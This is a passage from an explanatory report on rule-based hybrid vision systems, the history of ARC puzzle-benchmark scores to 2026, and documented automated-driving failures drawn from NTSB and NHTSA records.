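These results depend partly on the choice of VLM. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with InternVL3.5, which has 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning on scenes with three objects, it scored 97.7% on the shapes task with seven objects, nearly the same as VLC's 98.0%. So fine-tuning can produce a rule that carries over to larger scenes. But the model failed again on XOR, scoring 53.6% on seven digits, and its score on addition fell from 92.7% to 13.5%.

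The comparison also favours VLC in two ways. A person gave VLC the rule in a form that a computer can execute, whereas the VLM had only the sentence. The instructions for Prism's language model also required it to output only the answer, so it had to work out XOR over seven digits without writing anything down, which is hard for people too.

### Recognition sets the ceiling

All of VLC's errors come from the VLM, because the circuit always gives the right answer when the concepts it receives are correct. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by giving the circuit the true concepts, which produced 100% correct answers. Accuracy fell as they corrupted more of the concepts.

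In the tests of VLC, a picture's concepts count as correct only if the VLM gets every one right. A fully correct list always leads to the right answer, so accuracy on the task cannot be lower than accuracy on the concepts. It can be higher, because some mistakes don't affect the answer. On seven-digit XOR, the VLM read all the digits correctly in 48.8% of the pictures, but VLC gave the right answer in 60.3%. For example, if the digits are 1, 0, 1 and the VLM reads 0, 1, 1, the number of 1s is still even, so the answer is the same.

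A short calculation shows that this accounts for the gap. Suppose the VLM misreads each digit with probability e, independently of the others. To read all seven correctly 48.8% of the time, e must be just under 10%. The answer is right whenever the number of misread digits is even, which has probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)⁷) / 2

or about 61%, close to the observed figure.

The gap was larger on the shapes task with seven objects, where the VLM got every shape and colour right in 62.4% of the pictures and VLC answered 92.2% correctly. If a picture contains a red square and a blue square, the answer is "no" whatever colour the VLM reports for a triangle. VLC can therefore be right by luck when the VLM gets the triangle's colour wrong, and a different rule applied to the same concepts could turn such answers into errors.

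Replacing Qwen2.5-VL with InternVL3.5 as the recogniser raised VLC's scores on seven-digit addition and XOR by about 27 points each, to 78.7% and 87.4%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL to name concepts, instead of giving final answers, raised VLC's score on seven-digit XOR from 60.3% to 83.8%. On addition, it helped most with three-digit numbers, the length used in the fine-tuning, where accuracy rose from 54.6% to about 85% (two tables in the paper give 86.5% and 84.5%). Accuracy on seven-digit addition rose by only one point. Recognition can therefore also become specialised to the training pictures, though less so than when the model is fine-tuned on the whole task.

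The rule also did little to keep scores from falling when the digits looked different. Chen and colleagues rotated each digit in the three-digit addition pictures by ten degrees, and VLC's score fell 15 points, compared with 16 for the fine-tuned VLM.

A test on driving scenes shows that this approach is far from ready for use on roads. The task, from rsbench, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red light", and traffic rules that determine which of four actions are safe. Before fine-tuning, the VLM never got all 21 concepts right. After fine-tuning on concept labels, it got them all right in 37.3% of ordinary scenes and in 31.9% of scenes with combinations of actions held out of the training data. VLC with the fine-tuned VLM still had the highest task accuracy of the systems tested on both sets of scenes. If errors were independent, even a recogniser that was right about each concept 95%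 of the time would get all 21 right in only about 34% of scenes.

### Someone has to supply the rule

Chen and colleagues list other limits. People supplied the rules by hand, each task needed its own circuit, and the results don't show that the method is robust in open-ended scenes, where nobody has stated a rule.

They tried using a language model with 7 billion weights to turn the sentences into logical formulas. Its valid formulas for three-digit XOR gave the right output for 80% of the possible inputs, compared with 45% for the shapes rule and below 1% for addition. However, when the team ran ViperGPT, GPT-4o wrote correct Python for all three tasks. A stronger language model may therefore be able to translate a short, clearly stated rule, but deciding which concepts the rule should mention is a different problem.

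*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) addressed that problem for image classification. A VLM first lists visible features in some training images of each class, and a language model combines them into rules. An earlier system gave its language model only the class name. For basophils, a kind of white blood cell, it produced rules that mentioned an allergic response, which a picture of a cell doesn't show. Sinha and colleagues reported an average improvement of 5% over earlier rule-based systems on five datasets, and up to 50% fewer invented symbols like the allergic response. But because their method takes its visible features from the training images, it offers no obvious way to get a rule about something those images never show.

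### The program pitfall

Assembling a hybrid from pretrained parts also changes the problem of reasoning shortcuts. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared hybrids that learn their concepts from final answers, as DeepProbLog does, to versions that replace the trained recognisers with general-purpose models given only instructions and a few examples. In both, a symbolic program worked out the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

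| Task | Best trained hybrid | Best hybrid with a prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 86.0 |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6 | 71.0 |
| Family relationships in a text | 40.0 | 79.0 |
| CLEVR questions | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82.3 | 50.9 |

The trained hybrids did better on three of the five tasks. Stein and colleagues argue that part of this advantage comes from fitting the peculiarities of each dataset. When they added faint noise to the pictures of handwritten arithmetic, the trained hybrid lost 21 points, compared with 6 for the prompted one.

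They also describe a "program pitfall". A trained hybrid uses its program as a source of supervision, so if the program is wrong or incomplete, the recogniser can learn to report whatever produces the right answer. Reasoning shortcuts can arise even with a perfect program, but the program pitfall also includes cases where the recogniser must report false concepts to get the right answer.

The leaf task shows how this can happen. Its program is a decision tree that identifies the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. In one picture, the prompted model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reported a smooth edge, and the tree gave the wrong species. Scallop, one of the trained hybrids, reported a finely toothed edge and got the species right, although the picture doesn't clearly show any teeth.

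To check whether Scallop was detecting real features, the team took leaves that it had identified correctly and Gemini had not, and asked ten people about the features on which the two disagreed. People rejected Scallop's answer in 59% of the judgements about edges and 60% about shapes. They agreed with one another so little about texture that the result there is almost meaningless. The study suggests that Scallop's lead on this task overstates how well it describes leaves. But the majorities were narrow and the leaves were a selected group, so the study doesn't show how often Scallop gets features wrong in general.

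A prompted recogniser has not been trained to satisfy the program, so its concepts do not shift to fit it. If the program is faulty, the answer comes out wrong, which lowers the score, but an engineer can find the fault, which makes the system easier to correct.

### Reasoning in words

A model that writes out its reasoning can also apply a rule one step at a time, without a circuit or a separate program. Stein and colleagues compared the two approaches using Gemini 2.0 Flash. On CLEVR questions and on texts about family relationships, the hybrid's accuracy stayed high as the questions became more complex, while the model that reasoned in words did worse. Google has since released much newer models, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

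Another question is whether models trained to reason at length reason from the right evidence. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added something true but irrelevant to each picture in a set of picture-based questions, mostly from mathematics and other academic subjects. For instance, a geometry diagram might gain a correct measurement that the question doesn't need. GPT-5.5 planned most of the changes and an image generator made them. People then checked every picture, and 506 passed.

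The team compared several reasoning models with the ordinary VLMs they were built on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models. Of the five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL, it includes those with the smallest and largest drops in accuracy.

| Model | Original picture | With distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| MMR1, reasoning version | 83.4 | 75.3 |
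| OpenVLThinker, reasoning version | 82.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 |

Every reasoning version lost more than the model it came from, although the two had coped about equally well with noise, blur and similar damage to the picture. Wrong answers also mentioned the distraction far more often than right ones (53.4% against 9.1% for GPT-5). This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that models use the irrelevant detail as evidence, though a mention doesn't prove that the detail caused the error.

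The losses were not large, however. MMR1 still got more questions with distractions right than the model it came from. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL fell behind the ordinary one by 2.6 points, or about 13 questions. The newer Qwen models lost less than the older ones. The results show that training a model to reason can make it easier to distract, but they don't show that reasoning in words is useless in cluttered scenes.

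A symbolic program is hard to distract in this way because it uses only the concepts in its rules. The program for right turns takes three values, and an advertisement beside the road cannot affect its answer unless it causes the recogniser to report one of them wrongly. For the same reason, the program ignored the police officer. A VLM that reasons in words could mention the officer and take the raised hand into account. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested scenes of that kind or the strongest models available in late 2026.

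### What advocates of hybrids claim

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), who themselves work on hybrids, treat it as a hypothesis, not an established result, that explicit rules and reusable parts help systems handle new combinations of familiar things. Their paper, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, draws on discussions at a workshop that the French research agency CNRS held in October 2026.

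The encouraging results they cite come from structured problems. One system learned to sort and to reason about graphs on small examples and then handled larger ones. Another learned to add short numbers and solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks, and did better than ordinary networks on longer numbers and more disks. VLC's results are similar, because its test pictures mostly contained more of the same objects under the same rule.

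Marra and colleagues call for research on when such structure helps and how much the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge being valid in the new setting. The rule for addition is the same for seven digits as for three, but a rule permitting right turns at red lights is not valid when the car enters New York City.

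## Visual puzzles with unseen rules, 2019 to 2026

VLC could add seven-digit numbers because a person had given it the rule for addition. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples. Every puzzle consists of small grids of coloured cells, which makes recognition about as easy as it can be. A wrong answer therefore usually means the solver didn't find the rule or didn't apply it properly.

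### Why a high score may not show adaptation

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a familiar task is poor evidence of how a system would cope with a new one. Developers can raise a system's score without making it more adaptable, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or by training it on more examples. He imagined a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and plays by copying the move from the stored situation most like the present one. With enough stored situations, it would play very well but be useless in a different game.

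He also gave a real example, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

The argument counts against hand-written programs as much as trained networks, because the programmer did the adapting. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and a little experience into skill at tasks new to both it and its developers. Every ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, and he kept some puzzles private. The puzzles require only the kind of knowledge small children have, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist when covered. Two people who tried the private puzzles got 97% and 98% right.

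### A puzzle in three colours

Software usually receives the grids as numbers, one for each colour. In this small puzzle, modelled on a public one, 0 is black, 5 grey, 2 red, 3 green and 4 yellow. A slash marks the end of a row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 | 3 3 3 / 4 4 4 / 2 2 2 |
| Example 2 | 5 0 0 / 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 / 4 4 4 / 2 2 2 |
| Test | 0 5 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 | ? |

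Both examples fit the rule that a row turns red if its grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. The answer is therefore 4 4 4 / 3 3 3 / 4 4 4. In the first example, the colour could instead depend on whether the row is at the top, middle or bottom, since those rows turn green, yellow and red respectively. The second example rules this out because its top row turns red. A solver has to get every cell right, and the contests allow two attempts.

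### Search over hand-written operations

Chollet suggested treating ARC as a search for a program. Somebody writes a set of basic grid operations, and a computer tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into the right output. The winner of the first ARC contest, held on the competition website Kaggle in 2020, did this by brute force and scored 20% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

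For the puzzle above, useful operations would be "find the grey cell", "look up a colour for its column" and "fill the row". With 100 operations, there are a million chains of three and ten billion chains of five, so searching for longer rules soon becomes too slow. The 2020 winner later scored 17.0% on a comparable set of original puzzles and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition from 2025.

### Training on the puzzle's own examples

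By early 2024 the record on the private puzzles had risen only to 33%. That year it reached 55.5%, mainly because of a method called test-time training. A network's weights normally stay fixed after training. In test-time training, the software trains a language model a little more on each new puzzle's examples before asking for an answer. It also makes altered copies of the examples, for instance with two colours swapped throughout. The model then predicts the output grid directly, without writing a program.

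MindsAI scored 55.5% but did not publish its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Contest entries had 12 hours to solve 100 private puzzles on a single graphics processor, with no internet access. No system that predicted the grid directly with fixed weights scored above 11%. Similar networks did far better when they could adjust their weights to each puzzle, so much of the difficulty lay in keeping the weights fixed. But this method needs solved examples of the new rule, which every ARC puzzle includes but a driver at an unfamiliar junction does not have.

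### Programs that a language model writes and checks

Also in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt returned to searching for programs, but had a language model write them. GPT-4o wrote thousands of Python programs per puzzle, and his software ran each one on the puzzle's examples. GPT-4o then tried to repair the most promising failures. This method scored 43% on ARC's "semi-private" puzzles, which are unpublished but have passed through AI companies' servers. GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered the puzzles directly.

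Greenblatt's system used vastly more computing than a single answer would, so the comparison is unequal. But its programs could be tested on the puzzle's solved examples to reject wrong rules, which a list of guessed grids would not allow. ViperGPT had no solved examples to check its programs against. A wrong rule can still pass this check. If the puzzle above had only its first example, a program that coloured rows by height would have passed.

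Chollet and colleagues reported that program search and direct prediction tended to solve different puzzles. The top systems of 2024 combined the two.

### General reasoning models

The next large gain came from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and introduces the harder edition, in which several rules may interact or one step may depend on the last.

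The puzzle designers tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept those that at least two had solved. Every puzzle is therefore solvable, but a typical person may not solve them all. People correctly answered about two thirds of the test grids they attempted.

The table shows how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose, in percent.

| System | Date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting | May 2025 | 3.0 | semi-private puzzles |
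| NVARC, contest winner | November 2025 | 24.0 | private puzzles, $0.20 each |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31 | $0.81 per puzzle |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | late 2025 | 54 | $31 per puzzle |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6 | long reasoning mode |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4 | general model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0 | OpenAI's own table |

NVARC used test-time training and many artificial puzzles. Poetiq's software made Gemini revise its answers repeatedly, which raised the score but cost nearly 40 times as much as using Gemini alone.

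The private puzzles may no longer be as new to the models as Chollet intended. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code, though the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that ARC data were well represented in its training. A company could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that the private puzzles would resemble ones it had practised. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much such training had raised the scores, or whether it was deliberate.

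A model can also produce a correct grid with a poor grasp of the rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models that predate Opus 5 and Astra on the original public training puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether other grids followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to an input. The three proprietary models produced the correct output grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. The five models individually passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of a set of 50 newly written ones.

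Passing five tests is harder than passing one, and nobody measured how many people could pass all five. When a model wrote a correct program for the original puzzles but got another question about the same rule wrong, its answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time. Running the program would have exposed most of these mistakes, which is a good practical argument for letting an ordinary computer execute a rule once a model has found it.

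### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the solved examples with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at the release, the reference for each game was the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time, and the score for a level was

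(the person's actions / the system's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the person needs 10 actions and the system 20, the system gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. A low score can therefore come from slow success as well as failure, and percentages from this edition can't be compared with those from the earlier ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another. No higher score seems to have appeared by early October.

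A harness is the software that shows the model each frame and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. Remembering why it made earlier moves helps the model greatly when it has to work out the rules over hundreds of moves. In July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features greatly helped an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

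The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. But the 99.9% isn't a trick, since neither feature contains any knowledge of the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them and their cost, but rejects software built for the benchmark. Scores achieved with such software can be very misleading. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

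Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

### Which side the puzzles favour

In 2020, symbolic search scored 20% on the puzzles and deep learning scored almost nothing, which looked like good evidence for Marcus's view that networks need explicit symbols. By 2026, general-purpose networks scored far higher than systems using hand-written operations, much as Sutton's account of the field would predict. The claim that such puzzles require a hand-built symbolic search engine is no longer tenable.

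ARC scores rose when systems began to work on each puzzle at length, by retraining, testing programs or reasoning in steps. Larger models alone had not been enough. Companies scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC scores stayed near 34%. Explicit rules also reappeared in the newer systems' work. ARC Prize observed that Astra described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them and plan. This is closest to what Bengio had hoped for, a network that learns to reason deliberately. Marcus still has a fair point about the usefulness of symbols, but not about who has to supply them.

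### Clean grids and photographs

These results are weak evidence of whether a system would recognise a motorised unicycle. A grey cell in the small puzzle is the number 5 in every grid, unaffected by shadow, snow or an odd camera angle. The solver may have to decide which cells belong together as an object, but it is always given each cell's colour. In a photograph, no number stands for "unicycle", and the system must turn millions of varying pixels into something a rule can use. ARC mainly tests what comes after that step, which caused all of VLC's errors.

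*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader objection that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. In 2019, Chollet himself listed the lack of evidence linking ARC scores to success at other activities as a weakness of the test.

Unlike driving, the games also let a player learn by trial and error, and some have an undo button. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately left out language and cultural conventions, including green for "go", so the games contain nothing like a police officer's raised hand.

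## Failures on the road, 2016 to 2026

Automated cars on public roads encounter police officers, floods, roadworks and people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time, the car has to detect that something is there, classify it well enough, and choose the right action. A failure at any of these steps can cause the same crash, so the crash alone doesn't show whether recognition failed.

Two US agencies publish documents that sometimes show why a driving system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. In a recall, the company describes the defect on a form that NHTSA publishes. The company knows the software best, but it also has an interest in how the fault looks.

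### A trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed to the traffic, while the driver was supposed to supervise. An oncoming truck turned left across the highway. The car went under the trailer without braking, and its driver died.

Tesla suggested at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. That would make it a problem of appearance, like the snow on the stop sign. But the NTSB concluded in its 2017 report that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. NHTSA had explained in its investigation that the side of a trailer was not a valid target in the camera system's dataset, and that the radar was designed to detect vehicles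 moving in the same direction as the car. Automatic braking at the time was meant to prevent rear-end collisions.

The system failed at the first step because it never registered the trailer as an obstacle. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation, which Tesla's design had permitted. In 37 minutes of driving with Autopilot on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

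In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died. Tesla told the NTSB that the car's emergency braking was not designed to react to crossing traffic. Everyone involved knew about this kind of crash by then, so its rarity in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

### One pedestrian, several labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed her at 39 mph. The car's human operator was looking at her phone.

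The sensors worked. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her soon afterwards. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the system made of the lidar data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
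| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between not moving and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The second and third columns are linked. The system used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the system combined them with the usual goal of that type of object, which for vehicles and bicycles was to follow their lane. It never predicted that she was walking across the road.

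The system also never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, though pedestrians were a familiar kind of object. According to the NTSB, the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing where there was no crosswalk.

Even after the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did nothing for a full second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms kept making the car brake hard. A rough calculation shows what it cost. At a firm braking rate *a* of 7 metres per second squared, a car with speed *v* stops within

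v² / (2a)

which for 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) is about 28 metres. The car covered that distance in 1.4 seconds, so at 1.2 seconds it was just too late to stop. But immediate braking would have brought the impact speed down from 39 mph to under 20. If the system had predicted Herzberg's path correctly at any time in the first four seconds, it could have stopped with room to spare.

A better classifier would have helped, but so would keeping the object's past positions whenever its label changed. Even without correct labels, those positions would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber later revised the software and ran it on the recorded sensor data. In that simulation, the system identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause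 and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

### Glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable driver-assistance system, which also requires supervision. The agency had four reports of crashes that happened after a car with the system on entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one of the crashes, the car hit and killed a pedestrian.

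These are clear cases of covariate shift, since a pedestrian in dust is still a pedestrian. NHTSA began by asking whether the system could detect that visibility had become poor and respond properly, rather than whether it should have recognised the pedestrian. A car that can't make out the road could still slow down if it could tell that its view had got worse. Four crash reports can't establish how often the system fails in such conditions, and opening an investigation is not a finding that it does.

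### School buses with their stop arms out

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

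The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

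Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why cars that had stopped, or were stopping, set off again. The driving system has features to keep cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until Waymo released software that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. When a car was yielding to a school bus, the new software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then move off to clear the path.

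By this account, the cars responded correctly to the bus at first. They then misjudged whether they were blocking it, and the system gave that judgement too much priority. Waymo responded by changing the priorities so that getting out of the way no longer outweighs staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. The report doesn't say whether people wrote the priorities as rules or the system learned them, so the case doesn't support either side of the dispute over hybrids.

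The new software may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in that city since May, and any that happened before the software arrived would need another explanation.

Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but incidents continued. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles*, a spokesperson for the Austin district said that the 20th citation there came after the fix. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a different failure on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin in clear daylight and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the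 lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car then drove past the bus.

Here a human remote assistant gave the car the wrong value for a concept, and the car acted on it. The car had been the first vehicle to stop, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The preliminary account doesn't establish why the assistant got it wrong, or whether the car would have stayed stopped if it hadn't asked. A month earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

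On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents had been adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's document: "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo said in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

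The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents happened after it, because the period after it was longer. If there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 20 in the next 40 weeks of school, two thirds would have happened after the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. But the update did not end the problem, and at least one later incident, the January case, had a cause other than the one in the recall report.

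### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable on faster roads.

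The car had therefore detected the hazard and responded to it as one, but with an action that would suit a puddle. The word "potentially" matters because the surface of the water doesn't reveal its depth, and a car that stopped for every wet patch would be useless in the rain. The report doesn't give the probability the system assigned to the water being too deep, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the system misjudged the depth or judged it correctly and took too large a risk.

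Waymo at first left that choice unchanged. While it worked on a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. Within weeks, two of its cars stopped in flood water in Atlanta, and it paused service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Such restrictions work only if somebody predicts the flood before a car reaches it.

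### Freeway lanes closed for construction

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two separate sets of events covered by Waymo's next recall, which included 3,871 vehicles. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. According to the report, the cars did not recognise the signs, but it doesn't specify whether the system missed them altogether or detected and misread them.

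In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said its system wrongly gave priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. This wording leaves unclear whether any particular car failed to recognise the zone, or recognised it but entered to avoid another danger. The new software was meant to address both possibilities by recognising construction zones better, ranking them higher among hazards, and slowing the car when it might be in one.

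Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred them from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and had no remedy ready. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in those events.

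A second recall on the same day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo's system could evidently respond to an officer, unlike the toy program for right turns, which had no line about officers. But a driver also has to remember an officer's instruction while the officer is out of sight. The public account is too brief to show whether the car lost the instruction, misapplied it, or failed in some other way.

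### Fewer crashes, repeated failures

In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund, found that Waymo's taxis were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, Streetsblog reports. Waymo claimed larger reductions in 2025, with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. NPR noted that analyses by two independent publications supported the claim that the cars were safer than human drivers.

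These results don't conflict with the recalls, partly because most of the incidents above were not crashes. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, however dangerous the manoeuvre. Eleven days after the January incident in Austin, another Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Crash statistics include the Santa Monica collision but not the Austin incident, although only the Austin car broke a plain traffic rule.

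Even when unusual situations lead to crashes, they have little effect on the average crash rate. Suppose that human drivers have 5 reportable crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 1.6, which is 68% fewer. Suppose also that one mile in 1,000 involves something strange, and that robotaxis crash on those miles at ten times the human rate, or 50 crashes per million miles. Those miles would account for only 0.05 of the 1.6 crashes. If engineers cut the robotaxis' crash rate on those miles to the human level, the overall reduction would rise from 68% to about 69%. A crash study could hardly detect that one-point change, and robotaxis would crash far less often than human drivers with or without it.

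Rare and severe outcomes also take far more driving to measure, so the evidence about fatal crashes is much weaker than the evidence about ordinary ones. Waymo's system had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. US drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths in that distance, averaged over all kinds of road. A fleet with exactly that death rate would still have a chance of e^(−1.2), or about 30%, of recording no deaths.

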